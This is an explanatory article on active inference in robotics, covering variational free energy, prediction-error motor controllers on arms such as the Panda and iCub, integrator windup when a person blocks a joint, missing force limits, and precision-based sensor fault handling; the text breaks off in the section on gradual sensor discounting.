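# Active inference in robotics and its bearing on the safety of embodied agents

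## What active inference is and what a robot built on it contains

Active inference is a mathematical framework in which an agent perceives, learns and acts by minimizing quantities called free energies, which are calculated from a probabilistic model of how its sensor readings arise. It began in the late 2000s as a theory of brain function, developed largely by Karl Friston at University College London. Roboticists have since used it to estimate where a robot's limbs are, move arms, steer mobile platforms and plan. Robots move heavy parts near people, so their safety depends on how they form their estimates and what they do when those estimates are wrong.

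### Inferring what the sensors do not show

A robot arm has to take a cup from one of two bins. It has camera images, which contain glare and noise, and readings from its joint encoders. The cup's location is a *hidden state*, a quantity that the robot cannot read directly and must infer.

For this the robot needs a *generative model*, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states and the robot's own actions produce its sensor readings. If s is the hidden state and o is the observation, the model is the joint probability p(o, s). This is the product of a prior p(s), the probability of each state before the reading, and a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of the reading given the state. Suppose the prior gives each bin a probability of 0.5, and the camera software reports "left" 90% of the time when the cup is in the left bin and 20% of the time when it is in the right one. The total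 probability of a "left" report is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cup is in the left bin after such a report is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. The literature calls such a distribution a *belief*, without implying consciousness.

Inference about distances and angles requires two more terms. A *prediction error* is the difference between a sensor reading, or an inferred state, and what the model predicted for it. *Precision* is the inverse of variance, and it sets how much weight an error or a belief receives. If the model predicts a cup 45 cm away with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the camera measures 40 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the error is 5 cm. The camera's precision is four times that of the prediction, so the combined estimate is 41 cm. *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues, 2021) explains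 that a prior with high precision hardly changes in response to noisy errors. This is useful when the camera is unreliable, but dangerous if the prior is wrong.

### Variational free energy

With two bins the exact answer takes one line of arithmetic. Real models are another matter. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a small model with 80 unknowns that can each take ten values: the exact calculation needs a sum over 10^80 terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. The agent therefore works with a simpler distribution, q(s), and adjusts it until it comes close to the exact answer. *Variational free energy* (VFE) is the quantity it lowers in doing so:

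F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here q(s) is the agent's current belief about the hidden state, and p(s|o) is the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The term p(o) is the probability of the reading under the model, averaged over all hidden states. Its negative logarithm, −ln p(o), is the *surprise*, which is large for readings that are improbable under the model. Because the divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on the surprise.

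The formula seems to need the very things that the agent cannot compute, p(s|o) and p(o). The way out is to rearrange it:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

where E_q means an average over the current belief. This version uses only the belief, the prior and the likelihood, all of which the agent has. The divergence now measures how far the belief has moved from the prior (complexity), and the other term measures how well the belief accounts for the reading (accuracy). Machine learning uses the same quantity with its sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound".

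In the example with the bins, an agent that has received the report "left" but still holds a 50–50 belief has a free energy of 0.86. Shifting the belief to 82–18 reduces the divergence to zero and F to 0.60, which equals the surprise, −ln 0.55. No further change of belief can lower F.

For continuous quantities with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, and under a few standard approximations, F reduces to a sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision, plus terms that depend only on the precisions. Lanillos, Meo and colleagues (2021) work through this reduction in *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents*. Because of it, robotics papers use "minimising free energy" and "minimising prediction error" interchangeably. A low F means only that the readings fit the model, and a model with no person in it may fit every reading well until the arm touches somebody.

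### Changing the belief or changing the world

An agent can reduce a prediction error by revising its estimate of the world or by acting to change what it senses. Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023), in *World models and predictive coding for cognitive and developmental robotics*, give the example of an agent whose internal state encodes an apple when an orange comes into view. The agent can revise the state to "orange", which is perception, or turn its gaze until an apple is in view, which is action. Lanillos and colleagues describe both as minimising the same free energy, F, with perception adjusting the state estimate and action adjusting the motor command. The command affects F only by changing the sensor readings.

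In most control systems, the goal is separate from the estimate of where the robot is. In the basic form of active inference, the designer writes the goal into the model as a prediction, and the robot's movement makes the prediction true. Suppose an elbow joint is at 0° and should move to 30°. The designer gives the model a prior that the elbow is at 30°, with the same precision as the encoder that reads 0°. The belief that best reconciles the two is 15°. The model therefore predicts an encoder reading of 15°, and the controller drives the motor to remove the difference between this prediction and the actual reading. As the elbow moves, the belief moves ahead of it, and it matches both the prior and the encoder reading only when the elbow reaches 30°.

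The scheme is economical, but by design it makes the robot's estimate of its own position wrong until the elbow reaches the goal. Lanillos and colleagues list this bias among the method's open problems. It matters for safety because any other part of the robot that relies on the estimate, such as a collision check, would receive a position shifted towards the goal.

An agent uses variational free energy to score readings that have already arrived. To plan ahead, it uses a second quantity, *expected free energy* (EFE), to score each *policy*, which in active inference means a candidate sequence of actions. Lower EFE is better, and a policy's EFE is low when its predicted outcomes are close to the preferred ones and it is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty.

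### Four terms that authors often mix

The terms "predictive processing", "predictive coding", "active inference" and "free energy principle" differ in meaning, but Ciria and colleagues found that authors use them more or less interchangeably, and that in cognitive robotics it was often unclear which of them a given robot implemented.

*Predictive processing* is the broadest term, covering a family of views on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes only the errors upward. *Predictive coding* is a specific scheme within that family, in which each level of a network predicts the activity of the level below, and the errors travel back up to correct the predictions. Rao and Ballard proposed it in 1999 as a model of visual processing, and it could turn out to be false as a claim about real neurons. The *free energy principle* is a mathematical statement about any system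 that keeps itself in a limited range of states, including brains. *Active inference* is the account of perception and action that follows from the principle.

The term "active inference" has two uses. Ciria and colleagues use it only for acting to change the input so that it matches the prediction, and they call changing the prediction to match the input "perceptual inference". Taniguchi and colleagues apply it to perception, control and learning together. Robotics papers mostly follow the wider use, so a "robot that uses active inference" may contain anything from a joint controller to a complete planning system.

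### A principle about living things and a method for building robots

Critics complain that the free energy principle seems to explain everything, and its defenders partly agree. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call it "not a falsifiable theory" about how things behave. They compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which supplies what one needs to simulate a particular throw of a ball but does not tell anyone how to throw one. On their account, the principle yields a falsifiable claim only when someone commits to a specific generative model. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, likewise treats it as an "as-if formulation" that redescribes physical dynamics as inference.

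Whether the redescription fits living systems is a separate dispute. The derivation assumes that the system and its surroundings follow noisy dynamics with a stable long-run distribution. It also assumes a *Markov blanket*, a boundary of sensory and control states through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) examines when such conditions can hold, using simple linear systems as a test case. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), a largely sympathetic exposition, concedes that the difficulties are substantial and that the field is still arguing about them. De Vries also points out that the dynamics don't require us to interpret a system's internal states as beliefs about the outside world.

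Most of this does not matter for a robot, because its internal states encode beliefs by design. *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals* (2023) reduces the engineer's job to specifying a model with constraints on inference and supplying a procedure that keeps lowering the free energy while the robot operates. Such a robot can work well even if the principle describes cells and brains poorly. The principle's generality is also no evidence that any particular robot is reliable, since reliability depends on the model, the approximations and the tests.

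*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) formally defines the parts an engineer must specify when time runs in discrete steps: a preferred distribution over states or observations, a set of policies, a rule that picks an action, a generative model, and the distribution q that approximates what the model implies. The generative model here is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the true state is hidden. One table holds the probability of each observation in each state, like the 90% and 20% of the camera above. Another holds, for every action, the probability of moving from each state to each other state. In the continuous-time version, which suits motors better, two functions replace the tables. One predicts the readings from the state, and the other predicts how the state changes.

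An expert can write these functions by hand, or a neural network can learn them from data. The choice matters for safety because, as Lanillos and colleagues stress, the generative model drives the agent's behaviour but only approximates the real machine and its surroundings.

### Early robots and the promises made for them

Robots that worked in a similar way came before the formal theory. In their survey, Lanillos and colleagues trace them to Jun Tani's group, which in the early 2000s trained layered recurrent neural networks to predict what a robot would see and feel during a set of movements. When the surroundings changed, the robot switched to the matching movement in real time. Those networks were deterministic, though. In 2016, Pio-Lopez and colleagues applied Friston's equations to reaching with a simulated seven-joint arm, with all the models known in advance. Within a few years,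 the humanoid robot iCub reached for objects and tracked them with its head, which the survey counts as the first use of active inference for both body perception and action on a physical robot. In 2020, Pezzato and colleagues published an active inference controller for industrial arms.

The 2021 survey sorted this work into estimation, control, planning and "cognitive" skills, such as a robot distinguishing itself from others in a mirror. It proposed three benefits. A single objective for perception and action might let a robot work with a simple model and far less data, since the robot's own actions would help make the world fit the model. The link to neuroscience might give robots human-like abilities, including monitoring their own uncertainty. And a control system that runs on prediction errors throughout should detect anything unexpected, from a collision to a failing sensor. This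 last benefit is the most relevant to safety, but it was a forecast, extrapolated from what the survey calls preliminary experiments with robot arms.

In their position paper *How Active Inference Could Help Revolutionise Robotics*, Da Costa, Lanillos and colleagues (2022) went further. They promised accurate tracking in volatile conditions, control that adapts to changes in the robot's own body, learning from few examples, and robots that are safer and easier to explain. They argued that such robots would be safer because they seek information before committing to an action, measure risk explicitly, and should ask the user for guidance when uncertain. But "risk" here means how bad the outcomes are expected to be, judged by the agent's preferences, so the chance of injuring someone counts only if the designer has written it into those preferences.

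The two papers also call for some caution because they overlap in authorship and come from people who were developing the method. Lanillos helped write both, and Friston co-wrote the second. Both papers are fairly candid, though. Da Costa and colleagues admit that active inference had not yet been scaled to large problems as far as deep reinforcement learning had, and that it had yet to be shown practical outside the laboratory.

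Later reviews shifted attention to learned models. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) approaches the subject from the perspective of deep learning, and Taniguchi and colleagues connect it to *world models*, which are generative models, usually neural networks, that learn from data to predict the results of actions. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) uses such a model to control a physical robot. Assessments of the approach's larger promises have changed less. De Vries, who argues for the approach, wrote in March 2026 that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated" because, although small experiments support many of the claimed advantages, nobody has stress-tested them in large real-time deployments.

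### How it differs from rewards and demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward that a designer defines. Active inference replaces the reward with a *prior preference*, a probability distribution over future observations in which the desired ones have high probability. But if the designer makes the preferred probability of an observation proportional to the exponential of its reward, the goal-seeking part of expected free energy becomes expected reward, as Lanillos and colleagues note. Active inference adds a drive to reduce uncertainty, which is part of the same score as the goal. De Vries considers this a major advantage but acknowledges that several branches of reinforcement learning also represent uncertainty and explore.

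De Vries also argues, less convincingly, that active inference avoids the hard job of designing a reward. In the agents the paper describes, the practitioner normally specifies the preference model, which sets out what the robot should prefer, and can still get it wrong.

A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model is a large neural network, trained mainly on demonstrations, that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. One example is π0, which *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cites. In VLA research, unlike in active inference, "policy" means a function from observations to actions. The desired behaviour comes from the demonstrations and the instruction, whereas an active inference robot represents its preferences, predictions and uncertainty as separate quantities. These quantities can still be hard to interpret, since a learned generative model can be as opaque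 as any other large network.

These are the parts of an active inference robot, starting at the joints and moving outward. An arm that only reaches for things may need only a controller and sensor weights.

1. A motor controller that turns prediction errors into joint commands.
2. Precisions that weight each sensor, and that can discount one when it fails.
3. A planner that compares policies by their expected free energy.
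4. A map that the robot builds and uses to find its way.
5. A task hierarchy that connects a plan such as "fetch the cup" to the movement of the whole body.
6. A learned world model, for tasks too complex to describe by hand.
7. Prior preferences for the goals, with separate safety limits on what the robot may do in pursuit of them.
8. A model of the person nearby and of what that person wants.
9. The means by which people inspect the robot, predict its behaviour and correct it.

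## Moving a robot by correcting prediction errors

Motors move a robot arm by applying torque, or turning force, at its joints. A controller recalculates those torques, often a thousand times a second. In each cycle, an active inference controller reads the sensors, then adjusts its estimate of where the joints are and its command to the motors. Both adjustments lower the same variational free energy, F.

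### One cycle of the controller

Take a single joint with an encoder that reads its angle. Let y be the reading, μ the estimate (the centre of the belief), g the goal and u the command. While the joint stands still, the free energy is, up to a constant,

F = ½π_y(y − μ)² + ½π_p(μ − g)²

Here π_y is the precision of the encoder, and π_p is the precision of the prior that places the joint at its goal.

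After reading y, the controller improves the estimate by *gradient descent*, which means taking many small steps in the direction that lowers F fastest:

dμ/dt = −κ_μ ∂F/∂μ = κ_μ[π_y(y − μ) + π_p(g − μ)]

The constant κ_μ sets how fast the estimate changes. One term in the bracket pulls the estimate towards the reading, and the other pulls it towards the goal.

The command u does not appear in F and affects it only through the reading, so the controller multiplies two slopes, the change in the reading per unit of command and the change in F per unit of reading:

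du/dt = −κ_a (∂y/∂u)(∂F/∂y) = −κπ_y(y − μ)

The slope ∂y/∂u is hard to calculate because it depends on the arm's masses, posture and friction. In *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators Based on Active Inference*, Pezzato, Ferrari and Hernández Corbato (2019) replaced it with a positive constant, reasoning that a positive torque always pushes its own joint in the positive direction. The gain κ absorbs that constant. The command rises while the reading is below the estimate and falls while the reading is above it.

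For a moving arm, Pezzato and colleagues also estimate velocity and acceleration. The belief update gains a term for the estimated velocity μ′, so that the estimate travels with the joint:

dμ/dt = μ′ − κ_μ ∂F/∂μ

The prior now describes a movement instead of a position. It predicts that the joint will approach the goal at a speed equal to the remaining distance per second, which would shrink that distance by about 63% every second. The command gains a second term, proportional to the difference between the measured and estimated velocity.

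### What happens when someone holds the joint

Suppose the encoder's precision is 4, the prior's precision is 1, the goal is 1 radian, and a person holds the joint at 0.4. The estimate starts at the encoder's reading, so at first only the goal pulls on it. If each step adds a tenth of the bracket in the belief update, the estimate moves to 0.46, then 0.49, then 0.505, halving its distance to 0.52 each time. At 0.52, the encoder's pull (4 × 0.12) equals the goal's (1 × 0.48). Further readings of 0.4 don't change this balance, so more data will not correct the error of 0.12 radians, or about 7 degrees.

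Meanwhile, once the estimate has settled, the command grows at a rate of −κ × 4 × (0.4 − 0.52), or 0.48κ per second, for as long as the person holds on. It grows by 1.44κ in three seconds and 4.8κ in ten, and no term in the equations stops the growth. If u is a torque, the person feels a steadily harder push.

Letting go of the joint is dangerous too. Once the estimate has settled, the command rule reduces to du/dt = 0.8κ(g − y), so the command keeps rising until the joint reaches the goal and falls only after the joint has passed it. The command is therefore at its highest when the joint reaches the goal, and the joint overshoots. Control engineers call this build-up of the command *integrator windup*.

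Trusting the encoder more reduces the bias in the estimate but does not stop the command from growing. With an encoder precision of 99, the estimate settles at 0.406, which is almost right, but the command grows at 0.594κ per second, faster than before.

### The first controllers on real robots

Early work avoided these problems by staying in simulation. In *Active inference and robot control*, Pio-Lopez, Nizard and colleagues (2016) varied the noise in a simulated arm's vision and joint sensors to find out when its reaching stayed accurate. Pezzato and colleagues point out that this scheme computed its movements offline and relied on a separate position controller.

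Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng (2019), in *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots*, ran the method on the humanoid iCub. Their controller sent velocities instead of torques to three arm joints and one torso joint. It combined readings from the joint encoders with a stereo camera view of a marker on the hand. In one test, the hand had to visit the eight corners of an imaginary box. Its mean distance from the target was 0.67 cm, compared with 1.69 cm for inverse kinematics. That standard method uses a geometric model of the arm to calculate the joint angles for a desired hand position.

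That comparison gave active inference an advantage, because the inverse kinematics program made no visual corrections during the movement and the study measured both methods' errors with the same cameras that guided the active inference controller. The result mostly shows the value of visual feedback.

Other tests on iCub reveal more about how predictable the robot is. Random encoder errors with a standard deviation of 10 degrees barely changed the hand's path, while errors of 40 degrees caused oscillations and long delays. When the target changed, the estimated joint angles jumped towards it ahead of the real ones, as expected from the equations. When a person replaced the hand's marker with a similar one on a tool and moved it sideways, the arm moved the opposite way to correct a displacement that had not happened to its hand. Oliver and colleagues liken this to the rubber-hand illusion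 in people. A robot working near people can therefore move its arm because of a mistaken visual match.

In a 2020 journal paper, Pezzato and colleagues used active inference to control the joint torques of a Franka Emika Panda, an industrial arm with seven joints. They compared their controller with a *model reference adaptive controller*, which continually adjusts its gains so that the arm behaves like a chosen reference system. They tuned both controllers in simulation on a deliberately poor model of the arm, with box-shaped links and 20% random uncertainty in each link's mass. The active inference controller had six parameters in total, while the adaptive controller had 17 for each joint.

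The researchers then moved both controllers to the real arm without retuning them. The adaptive controller triggered an immediate safety stop. The active inference controller completed the movements between bins, with some initial jitter that was worst in the sixth joint. After retuning both, the researchers had the arm carry a nearly empty water bottle (0.1 kg) and a full one (0.7 kg). The active inference controller settled faster and oscillated less than the adaptive one. It also yielded more when a person pushed the arm, and this compliance made the arm jerk further when it released the heavy bottle.

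The two controllers are adaptive in different senses. The rival changes its gains as it runs, under rules designed to guarantee stability. The active inference controller keeps its six parameters fixed and copes with an unexpected load by changing its command until the error is gone. The same mechanism makes the robot push harder and harder against a person in its way. Pezzato and colleagues did not prove that the active inference controller is stable and left this as an open question. In their experiment, the rival's stability proof, which relied on idealized assumptions, did not prevent a safety stop on a badly modelled arm, while the active inference controller worked well on a few tasks without a proof.

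In *Adaptation through prediction*, Meo, Franzese and colleagues (2021) gave the Panda's controller a second source of information besides the joint sensors. One version of the controller learned from 9,261 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip, and the other learned from 50,000 to predict camera images. The researchers then disturbed the arm, without retuning anything, by strapping a half-full water bottle to it, tying an elastic band between its links, pushing it by hand, and adding noise to its joint readings.

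With the elastic band, the typical (root-mean-square) joint error was 0.0032 radians for the version that predicted the tip position and 0.0054 for the controller of Pezzato and colleagues. Two conventional methods had larger errors, with 0.0154 for impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring, and 0.0331 for model predictive control, which optimizes a short sequence of future commands. Both had shown clear offsets before anyone disturbed the arm, so the gap partly reflects errors in their models.

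Removing the camera from the image version left its error in undisturbed reaching almost unchanged (0.00321 radians against 0.00318) and let the control loop run at 1,000 cycles a second instead of 120, which made the motion smoother. The image version did best in the joint noise test. Meo and colleagues kept a black background behind the arm to make the images easier to predict, but a workshop with people walking through it would not have such a background.

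### Is this just ordinary feedback control?

A control engineer will recognise much of this. The *PID controller* builds its command from the error e, the difference between the target and the measurement:

u = k_p e + k_i ∫e dt + k_d de/dt

In a PID controller, the proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. In *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) derive this type of controller from active inference. They report that more than 90% of industrial controllers are PID controllers or the variant without the derivative term.

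The reason is that the command rule specifies how fast the command changes, so the command itself adds up errors over time. Position errors add up to an integral term. Velocity errors add up to a position error, which is the proportional term, and acceleration errors add up to a velocity error, which is the derivative term. The rule for the blocked joint, du/dt = 0.8κ(g − y), is pure integral control. So one can object that the robots above ran a familiar feedback controller under a new name.

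Baltieri and Buckley regard the equivalence as useful. Engineers have to tune the three gains against conflicting demands, such as fast response and tolerance of noise. In the derivation the gains become precisions, so a controller could tune itself by lowering F. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, adds that the derivation exposes assumptions hidden in PID control, such as a linear model of the sensors. An engineer who knows the machine can then replace them. Self-tuning has some practical support. Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) report in *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* that learning such parameters on a Panda arm damped oscillations and made up for poor initial settings.

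But the learned precisions do not measure how reliable the sensors are, as they should in theory. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, show that the learning rule sets the encoder's variance to the squared difference between reading and estimate, (y − μ)². On the blocked joint, with the estimate at 0.52, the rule would assign a perfect encoder a variance of 0.0144 instead of zero. Such tuning may still improve the motion.

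Active inference can also correct for some forces that the robot's model leaves out. In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019), Baltieri and Buckley simulated the task of bringing a 1 kg block to rest at a target on a frictionless surface. They compared active inference with the LQG controller, a textbook design in which one part estimates the state as accurately as possible and another calculates the best command from that estimate. Both stopped the block at the target. Then they added a steady force that neither model included. The LQG controller let the block drift away, and its estimate of the block's position was wrong. The active inference controller brought the block back to the target, even though its estimates of position and velocity were badly wrong throughout.

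The integral action explains this. A PID controller has it too, and engineers can add it to an LQG design, although the simulation's LQG controller lacked it. For a single joint, then, the objection is largely right, because one would expect integral control to produce both the robustness and the windup in these studies. The framework itself contributes a uniform way to add cameras and learned predictions to the same loop, as on iCub and in the work of Meo and colleagues.

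### Keeping the goal out of the estimate

Baltieri and Buckley also defend the biased estimate. They argue that an agent that perceived its situation accurately would have no prediction errors left to act on, so it must perceive inaccurately in order to act. This is true of a controller that can act only through sensory prediction errors, but Baioumy and colleagues showed in 2022 that a designer can give a controller another way to act.

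Their *unbiased* controller makes the command a variable in the generative model. With x for the true joint state, the model is

p(x, u, y) = p(u|x) p(y|x) p(x)

The goal moves out of the prior on the state, p(x), and into p(u|x), which describes what command is appropriate in a given state. For one joint, leaving out constants, the free energy becomes

F = ½[π_y(y − μ)² + π_x(μ − x̂)² + π_u(u − f(μ, g))²]

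The prediction x̂ is the previous estimate moved forward by the estimated velocity. The function f is any control law the designer chooses, such as a PID law. When both gradients are zero, the command equals f(μ, g) and the estimate is a weighted average of the reading and the prediction, as in a Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking a moving object. For the joint that a person holds at 0.4, the reading and the prediction are both 0.4, so the estimate is also 0.4 regardless of the goal.

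If f contains an integral term, that term still grows while the arm is blocked. But it is now only one part of the command, so the designer can cap it without changing the rest. In the original controller, the whole command accumulates over time, so a cap low enough to protect a person might also leave the arm too weak to hold its load.

Baioumy and colleagues ran 100 simulated reaching tasks with each controller on an arm with two joints. In one set of trials, an obstacle blocked the arm for one to three seconds:

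| | Original, free | Unbiased, free | Original, blocked | Unbiased, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the estimate (rad) | 0.042 | 0.0004 | 0.170 | 0.0005 |
| Overshoot | 0.12% | 8.44% | 43.9% | 11.7% |
| Settling time (s) | 3.70 | 5.15 | 5.04 | 5.86 |
| Final position error (rad) | 0.00003 | 0.0058 | 0.00006 | 0.0053 |

After a collision, the unbiased controller overshot about a quarter as much, and its estimate was more than 300 times as accurate. In free motion, however, it overshot more, settled more slowly and stopped about a third of a degree from the goal. Near people, the better response to collisions outweighs these drawbacks. Baioumy and colleagues expect better tuning of the integral term to remove the remaining position error.

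They repeated the comparison on a real Panda arm while a person pushed, pulled and held it away from its set position. When the person let go, the arm overshot widely under the original controller and returned smoothly under the unbiased one. They intended the robot to work in a shop, where a swinging arm could hurt a customer or crush fruit.

The paper also gives a "proof of convergence", but it covers only one dimension and shows only where the estimate and the command would settle if they do settle. It does not show that a real arm, with its inertia, friction and delays, will get there from any starting position. It also does not rule out a temporary bias, because the estimate appears in the command term of F as well until the command has settled. The arm's stability depends largely on the control law f, for which an engineer can use ordinary control theory.

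For the original controller, Pezzato and colleagues give only an intuitive argument that small enough steps should lead to the lowest point of F because F is bowl-shaped. This is correct for the estimate alone when the reading is fixed. In the blocked-joint example, the estimate converges if each step adds less than 0.4 of the bracket and diverges if it adds more. But once the arm is free, each command changes the next reading, so a proof would have to include the arm's physics.

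The repair weakens the claim that active inference is a distinct kind of controller. In the repaired version, a filter estimates the state and a separate control law turns the estimate into a command, which is the modular design that Baltieri and Buckley had set out to replace. This is an advantage for safety because engineers already know how to analyse, limit and test modular designs.

### A controller made of spiking neurons

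*Efficient and Robust Control with Spikes that Constrain Free Energy* (Urbano, Lanillos and Keemink, 2026) uses the biased form again, this time to build a controller from simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, as biological neurons do. A neuron fires only if its spike would lower F. Few neurons fire while the controlled system is near its target, which could save power on *neuromorphic* chips, whose circuits work with spikes.

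The main test was a swarm of simulated drones, modelled as masses moving in a plane. Over 30 seconds, a network of 100 neurons used 642 spikes. Nengo, a general-purpose spiking framework, used 11,608 to run the usual gradient descent and had a somewhat larger tracking error. With 400 neurons, Nengo still used about 19 times as many spikes but tracked the targets slightly better. The new controller kept following moving targets after the researchers silenced a quarter of its neurons, though less accurately.

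The controller's estimate lies between the measured state and the target, so the bias returns. However, the command no longer accumulates, because the controller calculates the force directly from the current estimate, as if a spring connected the estimated position to the target. On the blocked joint, the estimate of 0.52 is 0.48 short of the target, so a spring of stiffness k would push with a constant force of 0.48k. The drawback is that a steady load the controller does not account for, such as a heavier tool, would leave the joint short of its target, an error that integral action removes.

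Urbano and colleagues tested only linear systems in simulation, and they say trials on physical robots are a necessary next step. They applied sudden kicks to the simulated drones, but each lasted a tenth of a second, so the tests did not cover sustained force, such as a person holding on to a drone.

### Which controllers limit force

None of these control laws sets a ceiling on the total force.

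| Controller | Command | While someone blocks the joint | Limit in the control law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver and colleagues | Joint velocity | Command grows | Hand-tuned velocity limits |
| Pezzato and colleagues | Torque | Command grows | None |
| Meo and colleagues | Torque | Command grows | None |
| Baioumy and colleagues | Torque | Only the integral part grows | Optional cap on the integral part |
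| Urbano and colleagues | Force (simulated) | Command levels off | None |

A velocity limit does not determine how hard an arm presses once it is in contact, because that depends on the underlying motor controllers. The unbiased controller can also include a prior that favours small commands. This prior penalises large torques, but a large enough error can still outweigh it.

The Panda's final safeguard was the manufacturer's built-in protection, which stopped the arm when the adaptive controller failed. Meo and colleagues arranged their elastic band so as not to trigger it. They describe their controller's response to human pushes as safe, but they measured error in the joint angles and in the predictions. To support that description, they would also have had to measure the force on the person.

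## Weighting sensors by their reliability and coping with faults

A controller that corrects prediction errors depends on sensors that can fail. An encoder can freeze, or a knock can shift a camera. Disturbances missing from the robot's model, such as a gust pushing a drone, can also cause errors. A bad reading does more harm when the sensor has a high precision, because precision sets the weight given to its prediction errors. A designer can fix the precisions in advance, or the robot can learn them as it runs. Learning can reduce the weight given to a broken sensor, but it can also increase it.

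### Combining two sensors

Suppose an encoder reads a joint angle of 0.30 radians with a precision of 100, and a camera reads 0.50 with a precision of 25. With no prior, the variational free energy is lowest at the average of the readings weighted by precision:

μ = (100 × 0.30 + 25 × 0.50) / (100 + 25) = 0.34

If the camera then fails and reads 1.50, the estimate moves to 0.54, even though the encoder works perfectly. Lowering the camera's precision to 1 brings the estimate back to about 0.31. This correction only changes a weight in the same equation, so the robot doesn't need a backup controller for it.

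It can find that weight by lowering F with respect to the precision as well as the estimate. For one sensor with precision π and residual ε (the reading minus the estimate), the relevant part of F is

F = ½(πε² − ln π)

The term πε² makes a high precision costly when errors are large, and −ln π stops the robot from lowering F by ignoring every sensor. The minimum is at π = 1/ε², the rule that misjudged the perfect encoder on the blocked joint. Plain gradient descent could push a precision below zero, which would be meaningless, so Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, write π as exp(ζ) and adjust ζ instead:

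dζ/dt = −κ ∂F/∂ζ = ½κ(1 − πε²)

The precision π falls when the squared error is larger than 1/π and rises when it is smaller. The failed camera has a residual of 0.96, so its precision falls towards 1/0.96², or about 1.1.

### How learning can favour the broken sensor

Now suppose the encoder is stuck at 0.30 while the camera correctly reads the joint's position as 0.50. The estimate is again 0.34. The residuals are 0.04 for the encoder and 0.16 for the camera, so setting each precision to 1/ε² gives 625 for the broken sensor and 39 for the working one. The new estimate is 0.312, further from the truth. Another round gives precisions of about 7,200 and 28.

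This happens because an estimate based only on two sensors lies closer to the one with more weight, and the residuals are inversely proportional to the precisions. Each round therefore squares the ratio between the precisions, from 4 to 16 to 256, whatever the sensors read. Smaller steps slow this down without changing its direction. The rule discounted the failed camera only because the encoder had more weight to begin with. Baioumy and colleagues argue that a faulty sensor's prediction error "will necessarily be higher" because its readings and the belief drift apart, but this is not true if the belief follows the faulty sensor.

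To avoid this, the robot needs evidence from outside the two readings. A second encoder as good as the first, reading 0.50, would move the initial estimate to 0.41. The stuck encoder's precision would then fall to 81 while the precisions of the other two sensors rose to 127, and further rounds would take the estimate to 0.50. A prediction of the joint's movement can also help. If the velocity sensor shows the joint turning, an unchanging angle is suspicious. Records of healthy operation can help show that something is wrong, but not which sensor is faulty. A gap of 0.20 radians is normal for sensors this noisy, but a gap that persists for hundreds of readings is not.

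### Thresholds and false alarms

In *Active Inference for Fault Tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults*, Pezzato, Baioumy and colleagues (2020) simulated the first fault-tolerant arm in this line of work. It had two joints, position and velocity sensors on each joint, and a camera that located the arm's tip. Two seconds into a movement, they either froze the first joint's encoder or shifted the camera's readings. The controller set a sensor's precision to zero when that sensor's prediction error crossed a threshold, rather than learning the precisions. The arm could still reach its target using the other sensors.

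The hard part was choosing the threshold. The arm ran the original controller, whose goal bias meant that a collision or a distant new target could produce large errors in perfectly healthy sensors. The researchers made the threshold rise with the bias. For a single encoder, their rule amounts to raising an alarm when

|y − μ| > |x̂ − μ| + δ

Here x̂ is an estimate from a separate filter that has no goal, so |x̂ − μ| is the error that the bias should cause. The allowance δ covers noise and equals five standard deviations, which puts the chance of a false alarm from noise below one in a million.

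That chance applies to each reading, so at 1,000 readings a second, even a one-in-a-million chance could mean a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A wider allowance would make alarms rarer but hide more faults. With the simulated encoder's noise of 0.001 radians, the rule already can't guarantee that it will catch an offset below 0.005 radians. The scheme also covers only sensors. It doesn't cover failing motors or a missed grasp, and the robot's task planner has to retry the grasp.

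Pezzato and colleagues concluded that it would be better to separate estimation from control. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021), the follow-up, did so with the unbiased controller. Because the goal no longer distorts the estimate, a healthy sensor's error reflects mainly noise and imperfections in the model. The designer can record these errors during healthy operation and set the threshold to keep the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit. This threshold is easier to defend than one that has to compensate for the controller's bias, but movements or lighting missing from the recordings could still set off false alarms.

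### Gradual discounting and silent recovery

Any threshold treats nearly identical cases on either side of it differently. Baioumy and colleagues give the example of a rover with a safety limit of 15 degrees, which would treat a slope of 14.9 degrees as safe and one of 15.1 degrees as being as unsafe as one of 40. They propose learning the sensor precisions continuously, so that a failing sensor gradually loses influence.

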